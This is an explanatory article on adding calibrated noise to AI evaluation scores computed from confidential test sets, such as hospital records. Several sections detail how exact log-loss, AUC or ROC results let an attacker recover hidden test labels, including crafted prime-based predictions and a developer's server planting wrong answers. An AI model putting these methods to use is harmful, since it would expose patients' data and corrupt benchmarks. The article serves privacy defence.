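# Differentially private evaluation of AI models on confidential test sets

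## The audit, the test records and what differential privacy promises

Differentially private evaluation tests an AI model on confidential records and adds a small random error to the published result, so that the result reveals little about any one record. Suppose an auditor, an outside party that tests models and publishes the results, holds 300 hospital records. Each record contains one patient's case, which the auditor puts to the model as a question, and a physician's answer key. The model's developer sells it as an adviser on such cases. The model fails on 36 of the 300 records, a failure rate of 12%, and the auditor wants to publish this rate without revealing anything about the patients.

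The loss on a record measures how badly the model did on it. Here the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the failure rate is the average loss on the test set. The model's risk is its average loss over the whole population of patients from which the 300 came. The exact 12% is only an estimate of the risk, and the difference between the two is the sampling error. Any noise the auditor adds for privacy is a further source of error.

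The case is invented, but its parts are familiar. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, publishes its scoring rubrics, supplies the full benchmark on request under a data-use agreement, and withholds the source workbooks and the physicians' identities. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, analyse a regulator that releases noisy failure rates computed from protected audit data. They cite the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau published under differential privacy, as a precedent, but not as evidence that anyone already audits AI this way. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives guidance on judging such guarantees. "Privacy auditing" is a different activity, in which researchers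 test whether a training method is private, usually by simulating attacks on it.

### Who sees what

The auditor sees the cases, the answer keys, the model's answers and the exact failure rate. If the auditor has a copy of the model, the developer doesn't need to see any of this. More often, the developer runs the model on its own servers and the auditor sends the cases through an API (a programming interface), so the developer can read every question but not the answer keys. The patients and the public see only the published figure. For privacy purposes, the public includes anyone who might try to work backwards from that figure, such as an insurer, a relative or the developer itself.

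The auditor has two kinds of information to protect. The first is personal information, including both the fact that a certain patient's record is in the test set and what the record says. Revealing that a patient is in the set can be damaging if, for instance, all 300 cases came from a cancer ward. The second is the test material itself, which may be worth hiding even when it describes nobody. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give two reasons for hiding it. Test items that end up in training data no longer measure how well a model handles new problems, and a test of, say, cybersecurity skills may contain information that is dangerous in itself.

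Differential privacy limits what the published figure reveals about a record of either kind, but not what the developer learns by receiving the prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that testing through the developer's API hands over the prompts in plain text, and they doubt that contracts and no-logging arrangements can rule out an accidental leak into later training. An evaluator may also be unable to check whether the developer keeps to such an arrangement. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was for this reason tested only on a "semi-private" portion of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI and never on the fully held-out one.

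*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) distinguishes data security, which concerns who gets access to the data, from data privacy, which concerns what a reader can infer from results that the data's holder releases on purpose. Noise in the result cannot hide a prompt that the developer has already read.

### Neighbouring datasets, epsilon and delta

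An average over 300 patients can reveal information about one of them when someone compares it with a second average. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who regularly receives a count of staff in cancer treatment and notices that it went up on the day a certain person joined. In the hospital case, suppose the auditor publishes an exact failure rate of 12.00% for 300 patients, one patient withdraws, and the auditor then publishes 11.71% for the remaining 299. The first figure is 36 failures in 300 and the second is 35 in 299, so the model failed on the case of the patient who left. Anyone who knows which conditions the model handles badly therefore learns something about that patient.

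Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to rule out inferences of this kind. It is a condition on the procedure that produces the figure, and the procedure has to involve chance. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one record. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

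Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how far the probability of any result may shift when one record changes. If epsilon and delta are both 0, the results have the same distribution whatever the records contain, which protects privacy completely but makes the results useless. Delta (δ) is, loosely, an allowance for rare failures of the epsilon bound, and it needs to be tiny. Steinke suggests a millionth or less; Fioretto and colleagues want it far below one over the number of records. In the hospital case, for example, a delta of 1/300 would let the auditor pick one of the 300 patients at random, publish that patient's case in full, and still satisfy the definition with epsilon = 0.

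"Differ in one record" can mean two things. Under the replacement convention, the two datasets have the same number of records, but one record is different. Under add/remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes that add/remove treats the size of the dataset as secret, and that a replacement then counts as two steps, a removal and an addition. A guarantee of epsilon under add/remove therefore implies only a guarantee of 2 × epsilon under replacement. The hospital's auditor has told everyone that there are 300 records, so replacement is the natural convention here, and the figures below use it unless otherwise stated.

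### How much noise a failure rate needs

The sensitivity of a statistic is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. Take n losses, each between 0 and some bound B, and their mean

m(D) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n.

Replacing one record changes one loss by at most B and leaves the others unchanged, so the mean loss changes by at most B/n, which is its sensitivity.

The Laplace mechanism publishes m(D) plus a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric, sharply peaked curve whose density at x is exp(−|x|/b)/(2b). The scale b sets the spread. For any possible published value r, the densities under two neighbouring datasets have the ratio

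exp(−|r − m(D)|/b) / exp(−|r − m(D′)|/b) ≤ exp(|m(D) − m(D′)|/b) ≤ exp(B/(nb)).

The first step uses the triangle inequality and the second uses the sensitivity bound. Setting b = B/(nε) makes the last expression equal exp(ε), so noise of scale B/(nε) gives ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

In the hospital case, n = 300, B = 1 and epsilon = 1, so the scale of the Laplace noise is 1/300, or about 0.0033. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 0.47 percentage points. With 95% probability, the noise changes the result by at most one percentage point. If the exact figure is 12%, the auditor might publish 12.4% or 11.7%.

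The proof assumes that the auditor fixes B without looking at the losses and that each loss depends only on its own record. The second assumption fails if, for example, the auditor grades answers relative to one another. B must also be finite, because a loss with no upper limit has no finite sensitivity until the auditor caps it, a step known as clipping. The proof holds for any number of records. With 30 records instead of 300, the guarantee at epsilon = 1 would be just as strong, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.047, and a failure rate of 12% would be hard to distinguish from one of 5% or 20%.

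This assumes that the hospital trusts the auditor with the exact losses. If it did not, it could randomise each result before passing it on, reporting the true 0 or 1 with probability 73% and the opposite otherwise. This method, called randomised response, is a survey technique from 1965, and at those odds it also gives epsilon = 1. After correcting for the known rate of flips, the auditor would have a failure rate with noise of about 0.055. That is nearly twelve times as much as when noise is added once to the overall rate, because the noise from 300 separate results adds up.

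The main alternative to Laplace noise is the Gaussian mechanism, which draws noise from the normal distribution and needs a delta above zero. For epsilon up to 1, a sufficient standard deviation is √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) times the sensitivity, divided by epsilon. With delta at one in a million, this comes to about 0.018 for the hospital's failure rate, almost four times the Laplace figure, so the Gaussian mechanism has no advantage for a single number. It does better when the auditor publishes many numbers at once, because its sensitivity is the Euclidean length of the change in all of them together, while the Laplace mechanism uses the sum of the absolute changes. By the formula above, Gaussian noise becomes smaller than Laplace noise once the auditor publishes about fifteen failure rates computed from the same 300 records.

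### What epsilon = 1 means to an adversary

Suppose an adversary already knows 299 of the records and has narrowed the last one down to two possibilities. By Bayes' rule, seeing the published figure multiplies the adversary's odds by the ratio of that figure's probabilities under the two possibilities. The two possible datasets are neighbours, so this ratio is at most exp(ε), or 2.72 at ε = 1. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) converts this into a bound on probabilities. At ε = 1, an even chance can rise to at most 73%, and a 1% suspicion to at most 2.7%.

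| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | An even chance rises to at most | Standard deviation of Laplace noise (300 records, 0/1 loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 0.0094 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.0009 |

The bound holds even if the method is public. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), the attacker may start from any beliefs about the data and know every detail of the mechanism except the random bits it used. The auditor can therefore publish epsilon and the noise formula along with the result. Whether a given epsilon is small enough is a matter of judgement. The literature tends to recommend values below 1, but the values used in practice tend to be higher. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues concede in *Advancing Differential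 Privacy* (2024) that many large deployments ended up with settings that give little meaningful privacy, if any.

In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose choosing epsilon from the largest increase in an adversary's odds that the data holder will tolerate. They use the add/remove convention, where the odds can grow by a factor of up to exp(2ε), so a data holder who will tolerate at most a doubling should set epsilon to ½ ln 2, about 0.35. Under replacement, the same limit allows an epsilon of about 0.69. Their calculation assumes that knowing about one person does not change the adversary's beliefs about the rest. They warn that this assumption can fail in a small dataset, for example when the adversary knows how many people in it have cancer. That is a real possibility with 300 patients from one hospital.

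*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) describes what differential privacy guarantees without the assumption: an adversary will reach nearly the same conclusions about a person whether or not that person's data went into the computation. This is weaker than a guarantee that the adversary will learn nothing about the person. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker in an early study of smoking and lung cancer. The study's result may raise the smoker's insurance premium, but it would have done so even if the smoker had not taken part, so differential privacy does not count that as a breach. Likewise, if the auditor reports that the model often fails on kidney patients, every reader learns something about the care of any kidney patient who uses the model, whether or not that patient is in the test set.

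Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, provided it does not use the test records again. Suppose someone applies a function g to the published figure, such as rounding it, comparing it with a legal threshold or combining it with a voter roll. The output of g falls in a given set exactly when the published figure falls in the corresponding set of inputs, and the definition already covers every set of results. The auditor may therefore change a negative noisy failure rate to zero without weakening the guarantee. But the proof no longer applies if the auditor finds the noisy figure too far from the truth and draws fresh noise, because doing so uses the records again.

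### When one person supplies several records

So far we have assumed that each patient has one record. Cummings and colleagues observe that differential privacy research often makes this assumption and that real data often violate it. In hospitals, for example, clinicians copy text from earlier notes into new ones, so, as *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes, the same facts about a patient can appear in the notes of many encounters.

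The guarantee weakens at a known rate when one patient supplies several records. Two datasets that differ in k records are k neighbouring steps apart, and each step multiplies the bound by exp(ε), for a total of exp(kε). A patient with three of the 300 records therefore has a guarantee of ε = 3 instead of the advertised ε = 1. An adversary's odds can then grow by a factor of 20 instead of 2.7, which is enough to raise an even chance to 95%. The auditor can keep one record per patient and accept a smaller test set, or it can make the patient the unit of privacy by calling datasets neighbouring when they differ only in one patient's records. If no patient supplied more than three records, the second option gives a sensitivity of 3B/n, and the standard deviation of the noise in the hospital case rises from 0.0047 to 0.014.

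Test material that doesn't describe people needs the same care. If twenty prompts in a hazardous test set are rewordings of one request, the request itself needs protection. Record-level privacy at epsilon = 1 gives that request a guarantee of only epsilon = 20, which is too weak to be meaningful.

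## The case for publishing exact scores, and attacks that recover test labels from them

The auditor could publish the exact 12% without adding noise. The figure would then be as accurate as the test set allows, and nobody would have to explain epsilon to its readers. The risk also looks small, because one patient can change an error rate over 300 people by at most a third of a percentage point, and a reader who sees only "12%" cannot tell which 36 cases the model got wrong.

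Benchmark hosts already publish exact scores from hidden test sets. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition software on images that the vendors never see and reports the results in detail. The company Scale AI ranks language models on undisclosed questions. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, even lets contestants see the scores of their submitted predictions while a contest is running.

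Research data centres, which let approved researchers analyse confidential records, rely on checks instead of random noise. The National Research Council's *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005) describes restricted access backed by legal obligations and penalties. Reviewers inspect whatever leaves the centre, and they commonly withhold any figure based on fewer than a minimum number of people, such as ten. For *Are there ethnic and religious variations in uptake of bowel cancer screening?*, a study of 1.7 million people in Scotland, the researchers worked on a standalone computer in a locked room. A disclosure committee reviewed their results, and the researchers released counts only to the nearest 5.

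Rounding of this kind would have protected the patient who withdrew from the hospital's test set, because 36 failures in 300 and 35 in 299 both become 35 in 300. But this is partly luck, because if the model had failed on 38 patients and one of those had withdrawn, the rounded count would have dropped from 40 to 35. A reader who knew that only one patient had left could conclude that the model had failed on that patient. A minimum count would not have helped, since both figures are based on about 300 people.

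### Privacy from the data's own randomness

There is a more principled argument for exact publication. Differential privacy guards against an adversary who may know every record but one, and few real adversaries know that much. Breutigam and Reischuk (2025), in *Improving Statistical Privacy by Subsampling*, assume instead that the adversary knows only the distribution from which the records came. A procedure M has (ε, δ)-statistical privacy if, for every record j, any two values v and w of that record, and every set S of results,

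Pr[M(D) ∈ S | record j is v] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | record j is w] + δ.

The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but the probabilities are taken over the adversary's uncertainty about all other records as well as any noise in M. A procedure that adds no noise can therefore satisfy it.

Suppose the adversary knows only that the model fails on each patient independently with probability 12%. The number of failures among the other 299 patients then follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 5.6, four times that of the Laplace noise at epsilon = 1. The exact failure rate therefore has statistical privacy at epsilon = 1 with a delta just under one in a million, so the auditor doesn't need to add noise if this assumption holds.

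This argument fails if the adversary already knows some of the results, which the auditor cannot control. A hospital employee might know how the model did on 270 of the patients and could subtract those results from the total. There is then about a 2% chance that the model failed on none of the remaining 30, in which case the exact figure reveals all 30 results. The argument also fails when the auditor publishes twice. The same 299 patients appear in the figures from before and after the withdrawal, so their randomness cancels out when someone compares the two.

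Testing on a random subsample has two opposing effects on statistical privacy. Any given patient may be left out, which helps, but a patient who is included has fewer others to hide among. If a test on m records has statistical privacy with parameters ε and δₘ, then drawing those m at random from n records, without replacement, gives

ε′ = ln(1 + (m/n)(exp(ε) − 1)) and δ′ = (m/n) · δₘ.

For a proportion such as a failure rate, Breutigam and Reischuk find that the benefit of subsampling outweighs the harm. In their approximation for large datasets, testing m of n records multiplies delta by (m/n)² at a fixed epsilon, so testing half the records cuts delta to a quarter. The advantage is smaller when epsilon is small, and other statistics have to be checked case by case. They also point out that subsampling always makes the result less accurate, because the full test set would give the exact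 answer.

### Reading labels off a log-loss score

If the adversary is the model's developer, it can control the model's answers as well as read what the auditor publishes. Suppose each record has a yes/no label, such as whether a tumour is malignant, and the model gives a probability u that the label is yes. The log-loss on that record is −ln u if the label is yes and −ln(1 − u) if it is no, so it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The auditor publishes the average log-loss over all records.

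*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single exact score can reveal every label if the attacker chooses the predictions well. The attacker has to know how many records there are and that the score covers all of them, but needs no information about the records themselves.

Their example has five records, with the labels no, yes, yes, no, yes. The attacker assigns the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to the records and predicts p/(1 + p) for each prime p, which gives 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If L is the published score, then exp(−5L) is the product of the probabilities that the attacker gave to the true labels:

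exp(−5L) = 1/3 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 1/8 × 11/12 = 165/6912.

The attacker knows the denominator in advance, because it is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6912 whatever the labels are. Multiplying by 6912 gives 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth labels must be yes and the others no. No other set of labels fits, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation.

The score in this example is about 0.747. Even if the auditor rounded it to 0.75, only one of the 32 possible sets of labels would fit.

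With hundreds of records, the products become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the attacker has to process the records in batches. Aggarwal and colleagues calculate how many scores the attacker needs for N records. In the table, φ is the number of bits of precision and τ is the largest error in the published score.

| Published score | Attacker's arithmetic | Scores needed | Attacker's computing time |
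|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited precision | 1 | Proportional to N |
| Exact | φ bits | On the order of 1 + Nφ/2^(φ/4) | Proportional to N |
| Within ±τ | Unlimited precision | 1 | Proportional to 2^N |
| Within ±τ | φ bits | At most on the order of N/log N + N/log(φ/(Nτ)) | Polynomial in N and φ/τ |

In their simulations on an ordinary computer, one exact score was enough to recover all the labels in test sets of up to 10 records, but never in sets of more than 47. With one score for every five records, they recovered all the labels in sets of up to 10,000 records within milliseconds. One of their real datasets, about as large as the hospital's test set, contained the survival records of 306 cancer patients. With about 61 scores, they identified which of those patients had died.

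An earlier version of the attack worked in a real contest. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) describes entering a Kaggle competition to sort 512 cervical scans into three categories. Contestants could submit up to five sets of predictions a day and see the log-loss of each. Whitehill gave most of the scans a probability of 1/3 for every category, so that each added ln 3 to the total whatever its label. The rest of the score came from the four to six scans under attack, and a computer could try every combination of labels for those to find the one that matched the score. After 98 submissions, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a perfect score, and ranked fourth of 848 contestants without having trained a classifier. Kaggle based the final results on a larger test set, so he did not keep that rank.

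### Why noise of bounded size does not stop the attack

Suppose the auditor adds a random error of at most τ in either direction to the score. To recover the labels, the attacker needs predictions for which any two different sets of labels give scores more than 2τ apart. The true labels are then always the ones whose exact score is closest to the published score.

Aggarwal and colleagues construct such predictions from powers of two. They set the odds of yes on record i to 3^(2^i · N · τ), so that changing that label moves the average by 2^i · τ · ln 3. Any two different selections from 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on have sums at least 2 apart. The scores for any two different sets of labels therefore differ by at least 2τ · ln 3, or about 2.2τ.

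With five records and noise of up to ±1, which is more than the entire score in the earlier example, the attacker sets the odds on the fifth record at 3^160 to 1. The loss on that record is almost zero if the label is yes and about 176 if it is no, so that label moves the average by 35. Even the first label moves it by 2.2. The attacker can raise the odds to match any limit the auditor sets on the noise, because the log-loss has no maximum.

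Laplace noise is unbounded, but at any fixed scale it also fails to protect the labels, because log-loss has no finite sensitivity. The attacker picks a value of τ that the noise rarely exceeds and accepts a small chance of error.

Limited computer precision restrains the attacker somewhat. In the simulations, one score was enough to recover the labels of up to 12 records with noise of up to 0.01, and of up to 6 records with noise of up to 1. Capping the loss (clipping) restrains the attacker more. If the average loss must lie between 0 and B, at most 1 + B/(2τ) scores can be at least 2τ apart, so one score can distinguish at most that many sets of labels.

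*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends the attack to several other losses. For squared error, it gives the explicit predictions only for scores without noise. It names differential privacy, with noise calibrated to the loss, as a rigorous defence.

### ROC curves and AUC

Medical studies often report a different score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. A diagnostic model typically gives each patient a number, and the user picks a threshold at or above which to call the patient ill. The true-positive rate is the share of ill patients at or above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients at or above it. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The AUC equals the share of all pairs of one ill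 and one healthy patient in which the ill patient has the higher number. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing.

Matthews and Harel (2013), in *An examination of data confidentiality and disclosure issues related to publication*, consider an attacker who has the points of the curve and most of the underlying data. In their simplest example, the attacker has the data for nine of ten patients, four ill and five healthy. The published curve rises in steps of 0.2, so there must be five ill patients, and the tenth patient must be ill. The position of the extra step also shows that this patient's test result, which was 0.61, lies between 0.53 and 1.05.

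The method also works when the attacker lacks data on several patients. In a simulation with 100 patients, an attacker who knew the data for 90 could recover the disease status of the other ten. *Examining statistical disclosure issues involving digital images of ROC curves* (Matthews and Harel, 2015) extends this work to attackers who have only a picture of the curve, and to attackers who know different amounts of the data.

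The AUC is a single number and reveals less, but it is sometimes enough to recover labels. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four records in which an AUC of exactly 0.75 leaves only one possible set of labels. In larger test sets, an attacker who knows the model's ranking and the number of ill and healthy patients can work out some labels if the AUC is close to 1.

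A test set of 55 ill and 45 healthy patients contains 2,475 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. A model with an AUC of 0.985 ranks at most 37 of these pairs wrongly. The seven lowest-ranked patients must all be healthy, because if any of them were ill, at least 38 pairs would be wrong. By the same reasoning, the 17 highest-ranked patients must all be ill.

Recovering every label from AUC scores takes many more queries. Whitehill proved that the number of label sets compatible with a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test set, so an attacker cannot try them all. Whitehill (2019), in *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-Truth Labelings?*, showed how to narrow down the possibilities with pairs of queries if each AUC is exact. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, state that this takes at most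 two queries per record, or 600 for the hospital. They also show that publishing log-loss and AUC together can identify labels that neither score identifies alone.

These attacks date from 2013 to 2021. Research on label inference continues, but *LEA* (2026) and the earlier attacks it compares target the training labels of organisations that train a model jointly, rather than test labels.

### Which attacks survive the replies

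An honest developer has no reason to submit predictions built from primes, and the log-loss attacks are much less effective without them. But the developer's honesty does not prevent the ROC attack, which does not involve the developer, or the inference from an AUC of 0.985, which uses a good model's ordinary predictions.

Exact log-loss can still reveal test labels. Ordinary predictions have many decimal places, so different sets of labels usually give different scores. With 300 records, there are far too many possible sets to try. But if the auditor also reports the exact log-loss for a subgroup of ten patients, there are only 1,024 sets for that subgroup, and anyone who has the model's predictions can check them all against the reported score.

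Rounding scores helps against an attacker who has not planned for it. In a simulation with three possible labels, Whitehill recovered 93.6% of the labels from scores with five decimals, but only 47.8% with two and 38.8% with one. Random guessing would have recovered 33.3%.

A prepared attacker can do better, because rounding just adds another error of bounded size. Suppose the hospital's auditor publishes the log-loss to two decimals and, as contest hosts often do, accepts no probability below 10^−15, which limits the loss on a record to about 34.5. To change the published score reliably, a label must change the average over 300 records by 0.01, so it must change the loss on its own record by 3. The attacker can choose predictions for four records so that their labels change the loss by 3, 6, 12 and 24, and predict 1/2 for all the others. Each score then reveals four labels, and 75 scores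 reveal all 300.

The inference from a high AUC also works when the score is rounded. If an AUC of 0.985 appears as 0.99, readers still know that it is at least 0.985, which is enough for the inference. The method that recovers every label from AUC scores is not guaranteed to work on rounded scores, because it assumes exact values.

A strict limit on the number of scores is a better defence than either of these. Attacks that need 61, 75 or 600 scores cannot succeed against an auditor who publishes one a year, though Kaggle's limit of five a day was far too high to stop them. But even one log-loss score can reveal a few labels, and the attacker can choose which patients' labels to target. The attack on an ROC curve also needs only one published curve.

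### Whether a developer could plant such predictions

Aggarwal and colleagues show that an attacker can replace the top of any neural network with two layers that ignore the input and always produce a chosen output. But if every patient in the hospital's test gets the same prediction, the developer can learn from the log-loss only how many labels are yes. To recover individual patients' labels, the developer needs a model that gives different patients different probabilities, and has to know which patient got which.

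This is easy for a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because it sees every prompt and can choose each answer separately. If the auditor runs a copy of the model instead, the developer would have to build in a rule that computes the probability from the text of the case. The developer could then link a label to a patient only if it already had that patient's text.

The attack can also give the developer a bad score. In the five-record example, the score of 0.747 is worse than the 0.693 that a model would get by answering 1/2 every time, and few developers would want that published. Scores from private trial runs before the official test aren't published, so exact feedback from those runs is the greater danger.

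A failure rate reveals much less about the labels than log-loss does. On 300 records it can take only 301 values, so the developer would need at least 37 exact rates to determine all 300 yes/no labels. But two exact rates are enough to learn a single patient's label. If the developer changes only its answer on that patient's case between two trial runs, the rate rises or falls by 1/300, and the direction reveals the physician's answer.

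## The case for adding calibrated noise to published scores

An exact failure rate is safe only as long as its readers know little about the other patients and the auditor never publishes a related figure. The auditor controls only the second condition. Advocates of calibrated noise want a guarantee that needs neither. Differential privacy holds even against a reader who has the other 299 records. It also holds however the developer built the model, even if the model has memorised those records or the developer planted predictions in it to extract labels.

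Boyd (2014), in *Mitigating the Risks of Thresholdless Metrics in Machine Learning Evaluation*, explains why test records also need this protection. Suppose one hospital trains a model and several others test it on their patients. Even if the first hospital used a differentially private training method, that protects only the patients in its training data. The other hospitals' results can still reveal something about the patients they tested on.

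Noise helps hide whether the model failed on the record of the patient who withdrew from the auditor's test set. The exact failure rates before and after the withdrawal, 12.00% and 11.71%, differ by 0.29 percentage points. If the auditor adds Laplace noise to each rate at epsilon = 1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.67 points, more than twice the gap. Only the first rate used that patient's record, so comparing the two can multiply a reader's odds that the model failed on it by at most 2.72.

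Noise also works against planted log-loss predictions, provided that the auditor clips the loss. If the auditor caps the log-loss on each record at 5, no label can move the average over 300 records by more than 5/300, and the noise is set to that scale. The developer can then no longer make a label's effect large relative to the noise by choosing more extreme odds. The noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.024 to the published log-loss.

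### From 300 records to one published figure

For the failure rate, the whole procedure has five steps.

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor fixes the loss, the bound B = 1, the number of records n = 300 and epsilon = 1.
2. It puts all 300 cases to the model and grades each answer against that patient's key.
3. It averages the 300 losses and gets 12%.
4. It draws one random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/300, say +0.004, and adds it to the average.
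5. It publishes 12.4% with an interval, and states n, the loss, the bound, epsilon, the type of noise and what counts as a neighbouring dataset.

The exact average and the random draw stay secret, since either one gives away the other.

The interval has to cover both the privacy noise and the sampling error. If the 300 patients are a random sample of the population, the sampling error of a failure rate r has variance r(1 − r)/n, and the Laplace noise adds 2B²/(nε)². An approximate 95% interval around the published rate r̃ is therefore

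r̃ ± 1.96 · √( r̃(1 − r̃)/n + 2B²/(nε)² ).

For r̃ = 12.4%, this gives an interval of 8.6% to 16.2% (± 3.8 points). Without the privacy term it would be ± 3.7 points, so the noise added at this epsilon barely widens the interval. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is adequate here but inaccurate when failures are rare.

The auditor must compute the interval from the noisy rate. If it used the exact 12%, a reader could recover that rate from the interval's width. For a loss between 0 and B, the average r does not determine the variance, but the variance cannot exceed r(B − r). The auditor can use that bound in place of r(1 − r) and accept a wider interval, or use part of its epsilon to estimate the variance privately.

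The auditor also has to run the last three steps itself or be able to check them. Burnat and Davidson note that their analysis of private audits fails if the developer controls the release, because differential privacy only limits how much the output reveals. A developer that published "5%" whatever the records contained would satisfy the definition perfectly.

### Why each loss may depend on only one record

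The noise is large enough only if replacing one record moves the average by at most B/n. This holds if the loss on record i has the form f(xᵢ, rᵢ), where xᵢ is the record, rᵢ is the randomness the model and grader use on it, and f does not depend on the other records. The bound holds even though a language model usually samples its answers at random, because replacing one record leaves the other 299 losses unchanged for any fixed outcome of the randomness. Since the bound holds for every outcome, it also holds on average.

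If replacing one record can change k losses, including its own, the privacy guarantee weakens from ε to kε, as it does when one patient supplies k records.

An agent that carries memory between tasks breaks the condition that replacing one record changes only one loss. Suppose the model keeps notes as it works through the 300 cases. An unusual first case leads it to write down a wrong rule about a drug and apply that rule to 20 later patients. Replacing the first patient changes 21 losses, so the auditor's advertised epsilon of 1 is really 21. In the worst case, replacing one record changes all 300 losses, and the failure rate can swing from 0 to 100%.

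The auditor can fix this by restoring the agent to the same state before every case, including its notes, files and any stored conversation. To test how the agent learns over time, the auditor can instead divide the records into 30 sequences of ten and reset the agent between sequences. One record can then affect at most ten losses, so the auditor needs ten times the noise, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points.

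Graders can cause the same problem. Auditors often use a second language model to grade answers and show it a few graded examples first. If those examples come from the test set and appear in every grading prompt, replacing one of them can change all 300 grades. Using examples from outside the test set avoids this. Auditors can also keep using test records as examples if each record serves as an example for at most four others and they add five times the noise, about 2.4 points.

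A developer that runs the model on its own servers could deliberately break the condition. Its server could be programmed to answer every remaining question wrongly after receiving one patient's case. The failure rate would jump, and anyone who knew of the scheme could tell from the published figure that the patient was in the test set. The auditor can prevent this by running a copy of the model itself and resetting it between questions. Even with a hostile server, the answer keys remain fully protected. The server never sees them, so changing one key changes only the loss on that record, as long as the grader handles each record separately.

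### ROC curves, AUC and average precision

Some metrics compare records with each other by design. The AUC compares each ill patient with every healthy one. Boyd proved that with p ill and h healthy patients, and at least two of each, replacing one record can change the AUC by up to 1/min(p, h). With 150 of each, that is 1/150, twice the sensitivity of the failure rate.

The auditor can't simply scale the noise to this number, because it depends on how many patients are ill, so the amount of noise would reveal information about them. Boyd also rejects publishing the count, because someone who knew every diagnosis but one could work out the last. The auditor can't use the worst case over all possible datasets either, because a dataset with a single ill patient has a sensitivity of 1, and noise on that scale would obscure any AUC.

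Boyd's solution uses smooth sensitivity, an existing technique that changes the amount of noise only gradually between neighbouring datasets. For a test set of N patients, p of them ill, it is

S = max over i from 0 to N of L(i) · exp(−β|i − p|),

where L(i) is the sensitivity if i patients were ill. The formula considers every possible number of ill patients and discounts each by its distance from the real one. Replacing one record can change S by a factor of at most exp(β). The auditor then adds Laplace noise scaled to S for a guarantee with a small delta, or noise from the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, for delta = 0.

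With epsilon = 1, delta at one in a million and the standard settings for Laplace noise, β is about 0.034 and the noise has scale 2S. For 150 ill and 150 healthy patients, S is still 1/150, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.019, four times that of the noise added to the failure rate. For 55 ill and 45 healthy patients, S rises to 0.22, ten times the actual sensitivity, because a dataset with only one healthy patient is now close enough to affect S. The noise then has a scale of 0.44, which would make the published AUC meaningless.

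Average precision needs even more noise. The model ranks patients from most to least likely to be ill, and each ill patient is assigned the share of patients ranked at or above them who are ill. Average precision is the mean of these shares. A single healthy patient at the top halves the first share and lowers many of the others. For 150 ill patients, Boyd's bound on the sensitivity is about 0.067, ten times that of the AUC.

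*Differential privacy for classifier evaluation*, a 2015 conference paper by Boyd, Lantz and Page, tested its mechanisms for releasing private AUC and average precision on logistic regression models. The models used two datasets, US incomes and the health records of 9,948 patients, with diabetes as the label. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative records, the private AUC was reasonably accurate for epsilon above 0.25. Errors in average precision were much larger and fell more slowly as epsilon rose. With very small test sets, most noisy values fell outside the possible range, so the procedure returned 0 or 1.

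An entire ROC curve requires many numbers. In *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning*, Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014) began by considering adding Laplace noise to the counts of true and false positives at every threshold, but the noise in each count then grows in proportion to the number of thresholds. Their own method uses a fifth of epsilon to choose thresholds, by repeatedly splitting the model's scores at a noisy median. It uses the rest to count the records between thresholds, with a wavelet technique that keeps the errors small when the counts are added up. Finally, it adjusts the rates so that they never fall as the threshold drops, which causes no further privacy loss.

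They measured the area between the true and private curves on 558 text messages labelled as spam or not spam and 684 tweets labelled by sentiment. The table shows the median of ten runs.

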